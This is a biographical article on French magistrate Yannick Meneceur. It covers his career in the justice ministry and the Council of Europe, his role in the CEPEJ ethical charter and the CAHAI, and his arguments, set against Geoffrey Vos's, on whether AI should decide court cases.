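# Yannick Meneceur: career and views on artificial intelligence, courts and law

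## Training and career in the French justice system

Yannick Meneceur is a French magistrate who writes and teaches about artificial intelligence (AI), courts and digital law. He was a public prosecutor and ran a national computing project at the Ministry of Justice, then worked for several years at the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. He is now a justice inspector, lectures part-time at the University of Strasbourg and is writing a doctoral thesis on the regulation of AI. The most recent outline of his career is a speaker biography from the Ordre des avocats au Conseil d'État et à la Cour de cassation, the bar whose members plead before France's two highest courts. The biography is undated, but another speaker's entry mentions September 2025, so the document dates from then or later.

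Meneceur came to AI through computing work inside the justice system. In an interview with the software consultancy Avenue Code, shortly before his first book came out in May 2020, he credited his career to his double background in law and computer science. That background also got him his first post at the Council of Europe. In 2014 its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), which compares court systems, was looking for a "special adviser" who could measure how information technology affects the efficiency and quality of justice, as he recalled in *Le nouveau pouvoir judiciaire* (2021), the review of the Union Syndicale des Magistrats, a magistrates' union. His main writing on AI came a few years later. The earliest principal publications on his Université de Strasbourg CV date from 2018, and one is about the future of predictive justice, which uses statistics on past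 judgments to estimate the outcome of a new case.

### Magistrates, secondment and leave

The French word *magistrat* covers both judges and public prosecutors, unlike the English "magistrate", which often means a judge in a minor court. Judges and prosecutors belong to a single professional corps and can move from one role to the other during their careers. Judges are more independent, since they cannot be transferred without their consent, whereas prosecutors answer to a hierarchy headed by the minister of justice. In his accounts of his time as a magistrate in the courts, Meneceur mentions only prosecution work.

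Magistrates can work outside the courts for a time without resigning. On secondment (*détachement*), a magistrate works for another body and keeps promotion and pension rights in the corps. Leave from the corps (*disponibilité*) is temporary and generally suspends those rights. On loan (*mise à disposition*), a magistrate works elsewhere while their original ministry continues to pay them.

Secondment also has drawbacks. Céline Parisot, then president of the Union Syndicale des Magistrats, wrote in the same 2021 issue that it takes magistrates out of the judicial corps and that the government can revoke it under certain conditions. The council that oversees magistrates' careers makes only formal checks. She also wrote that a long secondment can last at most five years, so the first French member of the new European Public Prosecutor's Office could get only a five-year appointment to a six-year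 post. In the same issue, a colleague on secondment to the financial markets regulator was more positive, and emphatically said that a seconded magistrate is still a magistrate. The two views do not really contradict each other, because Parisot was writing about legal protection and her colleague about professional identity.

Published profiles differ on which of these arrangements applied to Meneceur. By his own account, he arrived at the Council of Europe on loan in 2014, won a fixed-term contract there by competition during his second year, and had been on secondment since 2016. OECD's *Yannick Meneceur*, an undated profile, also describes him as "seconded from the French judiciary". But ActuIA's *Yannick Meneceur*, a profile on a French AI news site, and the bar's biography both describe him as on leave from the corps. His own account is the only one with dates, and it should settle the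 matter up to March 2021. He may well have moved from secondment to leave in 2021 or later, since the ActuIA profile mentions a prize he won in 2021, and five years from 2016 would also end that year. This is an inference from the dates, as none of the profiles gives a reason for the change.

His job titles also vary. The OECD calls him both an adviser and a programme specialist, he described himself in March 2021 as head of a unit, and ActuIA calls him head of a division. These look like successive promotions, though only the head of unit title has a firm date.

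The table lists his posts with the best available date for each. If the only date is that of a profile or CV mentioning the post, he may have started well before then.

| Date | Post | Attested by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Court clerk | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
| Before 2014 | Analyst at the finance ministry | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
| Before 2014 | Deputy prosecutor working on cybercrime | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
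| Until about 2014 | Director of an IT project, Ministry of Justice | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
| From 2014 | Special adviser to the CEPEJ, on loan | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
| From 2016 | Council of Europe, on secondment | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
| From 2018 | Another Council of Europe department; head of unit by March 2021 | Union Syndicale des Magistrats |
| Profile from 2021 or later | Head of division, Council of Europe, on leave from the corps | ActuIA |
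| CV from about November 2024 or later | Justice inspector; part-time associate lecturer | Université de Strasbourg |
| Biography from September 2025 or later | Justice inspector; associate lecturer | Ordre des avocats au Conseil d'État et à la Cour de cassation |

### Computing, prosecution and the ministry's software

Meneceur trained at the regional administration institute (*institut régional d'administration*, or IRA) in Lille, one of a few schools that prepare recruits for management posts in the French civil service. He qualified as an analyst, which the OECD profile describes as a specialism in computer science. This qualification matches the grade of *attaché-analyste* that he held at the finance ministry. He has said that his earlier administrative jobs gave him database and statistical skills that later helped him at the CEPEJ.

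One of those jobs was as a court clerk (*greffier*), the official who keeps the case file and authenticates the court's acts, so he had handled court paperwork himself before he helped design software for it. His biographies give no dates for these early posts and do not record when or how he became a magistrate.

As a magistrate he served as a *substitut*, a deputy public prosecutor, and worked on cybercrime and counterfeiting. The biographies describe this in nearly the same words and name no courts or cases, so it is hard to judge how much of his work involved these crimes.

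He then ran a project at the ministry's directorate of judicial services, which manages the courts' staff and organisation. He described it in an interview with Avenue Code when asked what makes for good leadership in digital transformation. The ministry was introducing new software in the courts that handle criminal cases, to replace a set of older tools with one national database. He did not name the software. The old tools only met the standards of the late 1990s, but their layout suited their users. The new software was much more cumbersome and required staff to enter more information.

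Meneceur thought it was a mistake to put the staff's resistance down to a dislike of change, as some people did. He said the staff felt they were losing something that worked to meet an administrative need higher up. A national database helps a ministry see all its courts at once, but by his account the extra typing fell to people who gained little from it.

Meneceur concluded that a digital project depends first on close attention to end users, who must get a demonstrable benefit from the tool. In his view, managers should start from the organisation's purpose and avoid confusing means with ends. He added that "we also have to learn to give up digital" where it is the wrong answer to a need.

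This is one manager's recollection, given some years later, without figures on how much longer a case took to enter or how many staff objected. It is more believable than most such stories because he was conceding that the critics of his own project had a point. It also matters for his later work because, when he objects to a use of AI in the courts, he has experience of introducing software there and seeing it poorly received.

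### Return to France as a justice inspector

Meneceur had left the Council of Europe for the justice inspectorate (*Inspection générale de la Justice*) by the time of his Strasbourg CV, which lists a book from November 2024. None of his biographies gives the exact date of the move. The inspectorate reports to the minister on how courts, prisons and youth justice services run, and its inspectors do not try cases.

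The Inspection générale de la Justice's *Rapport d'activité 2025* classes 35 per cent of that year's missions as inspections of how a particular court or service functioned, and 31 per cent as studies of a theme across the justice system. Support missions, in which inspectors lend their expertise to another part of the administration, made up 15 per cent. Another 13 per cent were administrative enquiries, which can concern an individual's conduct, and 6 per cent were operational checks. Missions lasted six months on average. Inspectors discuss their main findings and recommendations with the people concerned before settling them, and a committee of twelve colleagues reviews reports for consistency and quality. A second committee, which the inspectorate set up in June 2025, tracks what the ministry does with the recommendations.

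Inspectors work inside the ministry whose services they inspect, so their independence needs some protection. In the inspectorate's *Rapport d'activité 2023*, its then head, Christophe Straudo, described recent changes meant to protect it. The rules now make the head of the service responsible for guaranteeing its independence and impartiality, and an organic law of 20 November 2023 strengthened the status of magistrates who serve there. People under administrative enquiry also gained new guarantees about assistance and access to the file.

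Sources also differ on his grade. *Inspecteur* and *inspecteur général* are separate ranks. In 2025 the service had 33 inspectors, 16 of them magistrates, and 39 inspectors general, 32 of them magistrates. *L'IA au service de la justice*, a 2025 report by the Ministère de la Justice on AI in the ministry, lists Meneceur as "Inspecteur général de la Justice (IGJ)". His CV, the bar's biography and a 2025 conference programme from Assas Université, where he was due to speak on AI and trials, all give just "inspecteur". The ministry's list is probably wrong. Many of the names in it are followed by the abbreviation of the member's department in brackets, and IGJ is the abbreviation of the inspectorate, so whoever compiled the list may have merged the service's name with his rank.

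The ministry still drew on his knowledge of AI after his return. He appears on the same list as one of twenty members of a working group led by Haffide Boulakras, deputy director of the national school for magistrates, which had three months to propose an AI strategy. The group collected 60 possible uses from staff and prioritised 12. It recommended giving all magistrates and ministry staff a secure AI assistant, starting in 2025, for research, summarising, drafting and transcription. Boulakras wrote in the foreword that the ministry should not take up predictive justice for now, except to show its limits and fight its harmful effects. This is consistent with Meneceur's published views, but the report is a collective text and cannot be taken as a statement of his own position.

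In May 2025 the inspectorate created a department for digital technology, data and AI, and in December it held a practical session on AI for all its members. Meneceur would be an obvious recruit for that department, but his biographies give his rank without saying where in the inspectorate he works.

### Teaching, research and the thesis

At Strasbourg he is a *maître de conférences associé*, a part-time lectureship that French universities offer to practitioners who keep their main profession. ActuIA lists this post alongside his post at the Council of Europe, so he already held it while he worked there. He teaches final-year master's students on programmes in subjects including cyberjustice, digital economy law, health data and pharmaceutical regulation.

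His main course there covers the international and European regulation of AI, the subject of his thesis. He also teaches a general introduction to digital culture and a course on generative AI (systems that produce text or other content on request). The generative AI course explains the technology to lawyers, then covers its social effects and legal and ethical rules. He teaches cyberjustice students about the digital transformation of justice, and students of digital economy law and electronic commerce about the certification of AI systems and how to run an IT project.

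He has also trained fellow magistrates at the École nationale de la magistrature (ENM), the national school for judges and prosecutors. In 2021 he was speaking there to trainees and serving magistrates about the Council of Europe's legal texts. He also directed the school's session on law and digital technology. ActuIA lists him as the session's director, and his later CV lists him as a former director.

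Meneceur was an associate researcher at the Institut des hautes études sur la justice (IHEJ) around 2020, before he returned to France. The IHEJ later became part of the Institut des études et de la recherche sur le droit et la justice (IERDJ), now called the Institut Robert Badinter (Institut Robert Badinter, *Réalités virtuelles et augmentées dans la justice*, 2026). Cairn.info's *Yannick Meneceur*, an author page on a French journals platform, lists him as an associate expert at the institute.

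He was scientific lead of the series "Décoder l'IA" ("Decoding AI") for the IERDJ and led its opening public day in Strasbourg on 23 January 2025. According to Université de Strasbourg's *Séminaire "Décoder l'IA"* (2025), the organisers invited practitioners, researchers and students to discuss the technical, social and legal sides of AI as its use spread. Workshops for the institute's members were to follow over the first half of the year.

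He created "Les Temps Électriques" ("Electric Times"), a podcast on law and digital technology, for Amicus Radio. ActuIA also lists him as a board member of the Institut PRESAJE, a think tank on justice and the economy.

Meneceur's doctorate at the University of Paris-Saclay, supervised by Alexandra Bensamoun, is on the international and European regulation of AI. He began it unusually late relative to his other work, after he had helped to prepare such rules at the Council of Europe and published a book on AI. His Strasbourg CV lists the thesis as in progress. The bar's biography, from September 2025 or later, still lists him as a doctoral candidate and a justice inspector, which is the latest known information on either role as of late 2026.

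## Work at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe drafts treaties and non-binding standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial and an effective remedy. The Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, makes the final decision on most texts. Governments also send delegates to specialist committees, which prepare texts with help from outside experts.

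Meneceur worked in the secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings, write them up and prepare drafts. He was not a delegate or an outside expert. Secretariat officials can have considerable influence on a text, but they cannot vote on it. In November 2020, for example, the chair of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) told the secretariat to compile all comments on a draft study, paragraph by paragraph (Council of Europe, 2020). A year later the secretariat drafted a chapter of another text, which the delegates then amended and approved.

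Officials seldom sign the committee texts they work on, so Meneceur may have contributed to texts that do not name him. His being on the staff when a committee adopted a text is only weak evidence that he wrote any of it.

### Comparing courts at the CEPEJ

The Committee of Ministers created the CEPEJ in 2002. Most of its members come from justice ministries or from the councils that oversee judges. Since 2004 one of its working groups has evaluated Europe's court systems. These evaluations took place every two years until recently and are now annual, according to the UIHJ (2026), the international union of judicial officers. National correspondents in the justice ministries supply the figures. The 2024 edition used 2022 data and covered 44 member states, plus Israel and Morocco as observers, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe publishes its 2024 report on efficiency and quality*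 (2024).

Two of the CEPEJ's indicators measure how well courts keep up with their work. The clearance rate is the number of cases resolved in a year divided by the number of new cases, so a rate below 100 per cent means the backlog is growing. Disposition time estimates how long the courts would need to clear their pending cases at their current pace. It is the number of cases pending at the end of the year divided by the number resolved that year, multiplied by 365. A court with 500 pending cases that resolved 1,000 in the year has a disposition time of about 183 days.

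In *Le numérique, levier essentiel d'une meilleure efficacité et qualité de la justice*, an article for the French review Annales des Mines, Meneceur (2018) described the CEPEJ's findings on computing in the courts. The article drew on a CEPEJ study from October 2016, which used 2014 data. The study scored each country from 1 to 3 on its equipment, its legislation and its management of technology. The three scores together gave an index from 3 (least developed) to 9 (most developed). Some countries already had very sophisticated systems, while others were still trying to get basic management software to work.

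Meneceur thought case management systems were the foundation for any larger change, because they link a court's departments and produce its statistics. Estonia's e-File and Norway's LOVISA worked well and won over their users. Belgium had spent heavily on a project called Phénix that never came into service. Portugal had to pass emergency laws in 2014 to extend procedural deadlines because of problems with its Citius system. Albania's courts made little use of their system, which staff considered unsuitable, despite considerable support from other European countries.

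France scored around the European average, yet its magistrates and court staff constantly complained about their software. This suggests that the index is better at showing whether a country has a tool than whether people can work with it.

The study also compared spending on technology with court performance. The states that had invested most did not consistently become better at handling cases. Other factors seemed to matter more, including an overall policy for organising work, project teams from several disciplines who stayed close to users, and studies of the return on investment. Because the study compared countries, it cannot prove what made any court faster, but its findings fit the lesson Meneceur drew from his own software project at the French ministry.

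The article then discussed open data, the release of court decisions as databases that anyone can download. France had passed a law in 2016 to publish nearly all its decisions. Meneceur pointed out that the courts had no uniform information system from which to collect them and no fully automatic way to remove names. He also doubted that raw databases would improve transparency much, since few citizens can use one directly. The public would depend on third parties to interpret the data, and someone would have to pay for that work.

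He reported that judges in the member states did not appear to use predictive software in their daily work. He announced that the CEPEJ would adopt an ethical charter on AI by the end of the year.

### The 2018 ethical charter

The CEPEJ adopted the charter at its plenary meeting of 3 and 4 December 2018. The vote was unanimous, according to the UIHJ, which attended. CEPEJ (2018) presented it as the first European instrument to set principles for the automated processing of court decisions and data. It is not binding. It addresses private companies as well as public authorities, and it encourages the use of AI in the courts, subject to five principles:

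1. Respect for fundamental rights: AI tools must be compatible with them from the design stage onwards, and must not undermine access to a judge or a fair trial.
2. Non-discrimination: developers and users must prevent tools from creating or worsening discrimination, with particular care over sensitive data such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health.
3. Quality and security: models should use certified sources and unaltered data in a secure environment, and their designers should draw on the knowledge of legal professionals and social scientists.
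4. Transparency, impartiality and fairness: methods must be accessible and understandable, and open to outside audit. Where trade secrets rule out publishing the code, a company can explain in plain language how the system produces its results.
5. User control: judges must be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from it. People must know if AI has processed their case, and may object so that a court hears it directly.

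CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) also contains a long study of the technology. Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Rennes court of appeal, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London, prepared the study. Agnès Maîtrepierre, a French judge, contributed, and five more experts helped to refine it. Lampos had co-written a 2016 paper on predicting the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, based on 584 of its decisions.

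Ronsin presented the draft charter to the CEPEJ's working group on the quality of justice in Riga in September 2018. According to the CEPEJ's *Meeting report* (2018), the group cut the number of principles from six to five and added "and their environment" to the title to cover private users such as insurance companies. The list of participants includes three secretariat officials, but not Meneceur. He is also not mentioned in the Council of Europe's *Awareness-raising and implementation of the European Ethical Charter*, a list of events in 2018 and 2019 at which officials and experts presented the text, although some entries give no speaker.

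There is still good reason to think he was involved. The opening of the charter's study closely matches his Annales des Mines article. Both begin with the uneven effect of digital change on Europe's courts and call AI the most spectacular of the technologies involved. Both then distinguish commercial claims from actual use, in nearly the same words. They differ on the length of the trial of predictive software in the Douai and Rennes appeal courts, which is one year in the article and three months in the study.

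The article came out in the same month as the Riga meeting, so it is unclear which text was written first. Meneceur may have drafted passages that the experts adopted, or he may have reused a working draft from his job. CEPEJ acknowledges that the secretariat did some of the research for the study's inventory of AI tools. He most likely helped to prepare the study as a member of staff, but that would not make him an author of the charter.

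The study had less evidence behind it than its length suggests. Few people replied to the CEPEJ's online survey of April 2018 and some companies were unreceptive, so the inventory relied on published literature. Its account of AI in the courts is also out of date. By early 2026 the CEPEJ had listed 176 digital tools for justice, mostly European, and reported growing use of large language models for legal research and drafting. Countries still had no systematic way to measure what AI applications achieved.

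The charter remains in use. In December 2023 the CEPEJ adopted a method for checking AI tools against the charter's principles, and revised it in June 2025 (CEPEJ, *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*, 2023).

### Digital policy and the CAHAI

Meneceur says he moved to another department in 2018, probably towards the end of the year, since his September 2018 article still placed him at the CEPEJ. The speakers' page for the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019* (2019) lists him as an adviser on digital transformation and AI in the directorate for the information society and action against crime. By then his work had widened from computing in the courts to the regulation of AI in general. According to ActuIA, he later became head of a division.

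The Committee of Ministers set up the CAHAI in September 2019 to examine, after wide consultation, whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Its members represented governments. Companies such as Facebook and Telefónica took part as observers, as did various civil society groups. Smaller groups, including one on policy and one on the legal framework, did much of the detailed work.

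The committee's first major text was a feasibility study. In October 2020 the policy group reviewed a ten-chapter draft. Some members wanted the study to keep every option open and not mention a binding answer in the opening chapter. Others said a list of options was not enough and the committee needed clear guidance.

Supporters of non-binding texts argued that such texts can guide national lawmaking. Supporters of a convention replied that existing treaties did not cover every aspect of AI, and that states outside the Council of Europe could join a new one. The group settled on a binding convention for general principles and non-binding texts for particular fields. The CAHAI adopted the study that December.

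The Council of Europe's *Compte rendu* (2020) of the October meeting lists Meneceur as a policy adviser in the CAHAI's secretariat, below its two co-secretaries. One of them, Clementina Barbaro, had been secretary of the CEPEJ group that approved the ethical charter. The secretariat presented three chapters of the draft, on the reasons for the Council of Europe's involvement, the scope of a legal framework and the organisation's existing work on AI. The minutes do not identify who spoke or who wrote the chapters. Given his experience, Meneceur could well have done some of the drafting, but his title is the only direct evidence of his role.

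In 2021 the committee moved on to the contents of a legal framework. According to the Council of Europe, the committee's steering bureau suggested that the legal group work on a binding instrument and the policy group on non-binding ones. The Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2021) of the policy group's March meeting again lists Meneceur as a policy adviser. He was also a head of unit at the time, so policy adviser may have been his function on the committee and head of unit his post in the directorate. Delegates at the meeting discussed how to assess the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and what governments should do when they buy or use AI.

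His name was no longer on the secretariat's list at the policy group's last meeting in October 2021. The Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2021) of that meeting lists a new co-secretary and a special adviser on digital developments, among others. He may have changed duties between March and October or missed the meeting, though these lists usually mark invited people who sent apologies.

The October meeting approved chapters on impact assessment and on AI in the public sector. Russia, then a member state, told the secretariat afterwards that it could not support either chapter. The chapters went into *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, which recommended a binding treaty with general rules for AI. The CAHAI finalised this text at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, and its mandate then ended.

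### The Framework Convention

A successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the treaty from 2022, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The Framework Convention requires its parties to ensure that the design, use and retirement of AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures to the same end. The treaty does not cover national defence.

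The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the ten that signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. Signing shows an intention to join, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. No signatory had ratified it by mid-2025, so whether it is in force in late 2026 depends on later ratifications, which the Council of Europe's treaty office records.

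Meneceur's documented contribution to the treaty was at the preparatory stage, when he was one of several officials who supported the CAHAI in 2020 and early 2021. There is no evidence that he took part in the negotiations after the CAHAI, though he may still have been on the Council of Europe's staff for some of them, before he joined the justice inspectorate.

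## His case against letting AI decide court cases

Meneceur thinks AI should help courts but should not decide cases. He first argued this in articles he wrote under his own name while working at the Council of Europe, so they show his views more directly than the committee texts do. The debate was then mostly about predictive justice, and he later applied much of the same reasoning to generative AI.

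### Past judgments and the law

His argument starts with legal language. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote that legal rules have an "open texture", because general words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but someone has to decide whether it covers a bicycle.

In Meneceur's view, past judgments always leave gaps. The parties argue over how to fill them, and the judge chooses between their arguments. Statistics on past cases can show how courts usually decide, but they do not apply the law to a new dispute.

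In *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l’épreuve du développement de l’intelligence artificielle* (October 2018), Meneceur explained how predictive software would handle divorce. French courts can order one spouse to pay the other a sum that makes up for the gap in their living standards after the marriage ends. The software learns from many judgments how the sum awarded relates to factors such as the length of the marriage, the spouses' ages, health and jobs, and the difference in their wealth. For a new couple, it estimates the chance of a payment and the likely range.

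Suppose the software predicts a payment of between €40,000 and €60,000 after a twenty-year marriage. The wife worked unpaid in her husband's business, and none of the judgments in the data deals with that situation. Her lawyer argues that this work should increase the payment. The husband's lawyer replies that she has already received her share through the couple's joint property. The software has no variable for the unpaid work, so its estimate is the same whichever lawyer is right, and the judge still has to decide whether the work should increase the payment.

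If the law fixed the payment at €2,000 for each year of marriage, a clerk or a simple program could work out the €40,000 due after twenty years. Meneceur regards applying such a rule, which leaves no discretion, as administration rather than justice.

He also warned against confusing correlation with cause. If payments are higher in judgments that mention adultery, the adultery may have influenced the judges, or those marriages may differ in some other way. Researchers can measure the air temperature and check whether it affects ice cream sales, but patterns in the wording of judgments are much harder to interpret.

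Meneceur returned to the subject in 2019 in *Artificial intelligence and judicial memory: The great misunderstanding*, which he wrote with Clementina Barbaro, his colleague at the Council of Europe, and which came out in English in 2021. He argues that past decisions record how judges filled earlier gaps, and that a later court may have good reasons to fill a new one differently.

### Bias and responsibility

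The 2018 article's main example of harm is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It relies on a questionnaire with 137 entries. None is about race, but other information, such as where someone lives, can indirectly stand in for it. Journalists at ProPublica checked the program's predictions for almost 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found that 61 per cent were right. The program overestimated the risk for black defendants, and it classed white reoffenders as low risk about twice as often as black ones.

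The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant the same risk of reoffending whatever the person's race. Meneceur cited the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi, who thought both sides could be right because they had measured different things. An invented example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Receive a high score | 50 | 20 |
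| High scorers who reoffend | 35 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

A high score is equally reliable in both groups, yet people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get one. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot equalize both the reliability of high scores and this error rate. Someone has to choose which to equalize, and Meneceur thought the law and the courts should do so, not a private company.

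He saw the same danger in civil cases. Software might predict different divorce payments for couples in the same financial position because they live in different places, and nobody could explain why.

The article therefore argued that judges should remain responsible for their decisions and should not base them solely on a program's proposal. It said judges should not face liability just for departing from such a proposal, and that anyone who wants a judge to hear their case should still be able to have one. The article's six proposed principles along these lines closely match the CEPEJ's ethical charter, which followed two months later.

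### From prediction to generative AI

The objection that statistics are not legal reasoning needed updating because generative AI can write what looks like a finished judgment, whereas predictive software gives a probability or a range. Meneceur published a book on generative AI in 2024 and, in 2025, an article in the review *Les Cahiers de la Justice* subtitled "Ambitions of an approximation industry". The subtitle reflects a concern, also present in his later work, that a text can be close to what a court would write without being legally right.

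Meneceur gave more detail in December 2025 in *La transformation numérique de la justice*, a study of computing in the French courts. He called it an illusion that a language model could understand justice by reading millions of published decisions. The model has access only to the final text, not to the hearing, the exchanges between the parties or how the case developed. It may also give too much weight to first-instance decisions, because they are numerous, and too little to the rare judgments that settle a point of law, which carry more weight in French legal method.

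These points are strongest against a model trained only on published judgments. A court could give a newer system the whole case file and a transcript of the hearing, and a search tool could put the leading judgments first. These changes would reduce the technical problem but would not settle who should decide the case.

Meneceur supports AI for managing courts, searching case law and other tasks that help people do their jobs. In the 2025 study he suggested that lawyers may need better tools more urgently than the public needs online portals, because a lawyer can see how different procedures fit together when, for example, a divorce also involves domestic violence or a housing dispute. He also wanted the state to control any system that handles confidential files. One option was to run smaller models on court staff's own computers, even if they perform worse than cloud models.

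### The study of French courts

Meneceur directed the study with four cohorts of master's students in cyberjustice at Strasbourg, from 2022–23 to 2025–26. They heard 24 speakers, including judges, prosecutors, ministry officials and academics, and drew on published work. The last cohort finished and proofread the text. The study is most useful for the history of projects and the experience of people who worked on them. Its comparative figures come from European institutions, and the team did not test any AI tools.

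Meneceur found that clerks and a few magistrates began to computerise their own courts in the 1980s, and that by the early 1990s French courts were among the best-equipped parts of the country's administration. But each court had its own system, which made maintenance difficult, and the ministry centralised the work in the 2000s. Software from the 1990s was still handling civil cases in 2025.

France now ranks in the bottom third of both European comparisons in the study:

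| Measure | Scale | France | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, courts (2023 data) | 0–7 | 3.5 | Estonia and Germany: 6 |
| European Commission, prosecutors (2023 data) | 0–7 | 3 | Austria: 6 |
| CEPEJ, all courts (2022 data) | 0–10 | 2.88 | Median: 3.4; Estonia: 7.6 |
| CEPEJ, civil justice | 0–10 | 1.8 | French administrative justice: 5.3 |
| CEPEJ, criminal justice | 0–10 | 1.4 | French administrative justice: 5.3 |

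A 2019 law provided €530 million and 260 extra posts for court computing, but in 2022 the national audit court described the programme as closer to catching up than to transformation. Even so, about two-thirds of the 4.5 million criminal case files that the interior ministry sends each year now go through a digital process, and text message reminders cut missed appointments by 30 per cent in one project.

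One judge wrote an application that fills in standard parts of judgments and checks consumer loans by calculating the true annual interest rate and comparing it with the legal maximum. More than a hundred judges came to use it regularly. Under Meneceur's argument, machines can do this kind of fixed calculation, which gives judges more time for difficult reasoning. But the tool developed outside the ministry's control, which raised questions about security and who would maintain it.

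The release of court decisions as open data has also been slow. Before the 2016 law on publishing court decisions, only 0.3 per cent of decisions from the ordinary courts and 9 per cent from the administrative courts were public. The full release was due in 2025, but according to the study, some decisions, especially criminal ones, would probably not be released until 2027 or 2028. The technical obstacles Meneceur described in 2018 remained, and courts also write judgments in different ways. In July 2025 a working group proposed hiding the names of all magistrates and clerks by default, with fuller access for certain users, possibly for a fee.

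The ministry's DataJust project shows how these problems affect AI. A decree of March 2020 authorised a two-year trial of machine learning to produce compensation scales for personal injury. Meneceur discussed it that September in *DataJust face aux défis de l’intelligence artificielle*. The developers had to assess 40 criteria and had only appeal decisions to use, which skewed the data. The ministry abandoned the project in January 2022. Its failure shows that a seemingly mechanical task can be hard to automate, but it is weak evidence of what a system could do now, because the project used older technology and incomplete data.

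The study concluded that the French justice system had avoided treating technology as the solution to everything and had found a balanced approach to AI. It also warned of a serious risk of disappointment, because an official assistant might perform worse than commercial products or become one more program that does not connect to the others. Staff already use commercial AI tools without permission, which could expose confidential data.

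### Two French reports on AI

Meneceur based his favourable conclusion partly on two official reports from 2025. One was the justice ministry's AI strategy. He had belonged to the working group behind it, and the group's leader, Haffide Boulakras, spoke to his students for the study, so his assessment is not an outsider's.

The ministry would develop tools for particular tasks in 2026 and 2027, after the secure assistant planned for 2025, and move everything to its own infrastructure from 2028. The group also proposed a label for trustworthy AI in justice and a chart to help staff work out which laws apply to a tool. The minister, Gérald Darmanin, set up an AI programme and an observatory soon after receiving the report.

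The other report came from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, in April 2025. The court already used machine learning to remove names from judgments and to send appeals to the right chamber. Its working group used ethical, legal and practical criteria to assess further uses in research, drafting and the analysis of parties' arguments. It expected most of these uses to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, according to the text on Vie publique, a government information site.

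The group found no acceptable use of AI to help judges reach a decision. It wanted to preserve the judge's full role, and feared that judges would come to depend on the tools and that case law would stop developing. The group's position is close to Meneceur's but stricter in one respect, because his 2018 principles would let a judge consider a program's proposal as long as the decision did not rest on it alone.

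### What AI can do

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects AI to go much further. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech he gave in Edinburgh in April, Vos (2026) predicted that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. He expects courts to use them at first only when the parties agree, but he thinks parties would soon agree automatically because a machine would be far quicker and cheaper.

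Cost matters because most legal problems are small. Vos estimated that about 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, such as an argument with a utility company or over an online purchase. Many would probably give up before reaching a judge, so a reliable machine could give them a decision they would not otherwise get. Vos also thinks younger people care more about a quick, fair solution than about a courtroom.

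His main example is personal injury compensation, the same task DataJust failed at. He thinks the calculation is largely mechanical once a machine has all the relevant recent judgments. He cited a report by the Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, that recommended considering algorithms for this kind of case.

Meneceur's early technical objections are now mostly out of date. In 2018 he wrote that machine-learning models were highly specialised and hard to apply to other tasks, and his first book came out in 2020, well before ChatGPT. General-purpose models can now search case law, summarise a file, compare both sides' arguments and draft a reasoned judgment. In the divorce example, a current model could discuss the wife's unpaid work even if no earlier judgment mentioned it.

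Hart's idea does not rule this out either. Open texture creates doubtful cases but leaves many clear ones, and Vos has the clear ones in mind. Meneceur could answer that deciding clear cases is administration. That would narrow the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide which cases are clear, and a person with an unusual problem may not know how to explain why it is unusual. Vos cited no test comparing machines with judges on routine cases, so the claim that machines will be as reliable as judges remains a prediction, though a plausible one.

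### Whether people are owed a human judge

Even a perfectly reliable machine might not be an acceptable judge, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". In another speech, *AI in Arbitration* (Judiciary of England and Wales), Vos said that an AI probably does not qualify, though he acknowledged that others disagree.

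Vos also thinks a court's final decision differs from other official decisions because it is a person's last chance to assert their rights. He would keep human judges for final appeals about basic rights and for developing legal principles. He thinks people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after careful public debate and new legislation. *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Vos repeated the condition about consent in Sydney in August. Briggs (2026), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, wants the legal system to identify now what its human elements contribute to the rule of law, before those elements erode.

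Vos and Meneceur differ less on consent than they first appear to. Meneceur's 2018 principles protect people who want a judge, and he accepted that parties can choose private arbitration if the ordinary courts keep some control over it. But the choice may not be a real one. The 2025 study mentions e-Court, a Dutch online arbitration service that caused controversy because users were poorly informed about what arbitration meant and could mistake the service for a public court. Someone who must choose between a machine today and a judge in two years may also not feel free to refuse the machine.

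Human approval can also become a formality. Vos has warned that a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations to check will approve them under pressure of time and money, according to Legal Futures' *Vos: Humans “likely to accept” AI judges for small disputes*. This is a serious problem for Meneceur's position too, because he wants AI to support judges without replacing them, and a judge who always accepts the proposed answer has in practice handed over the decision.

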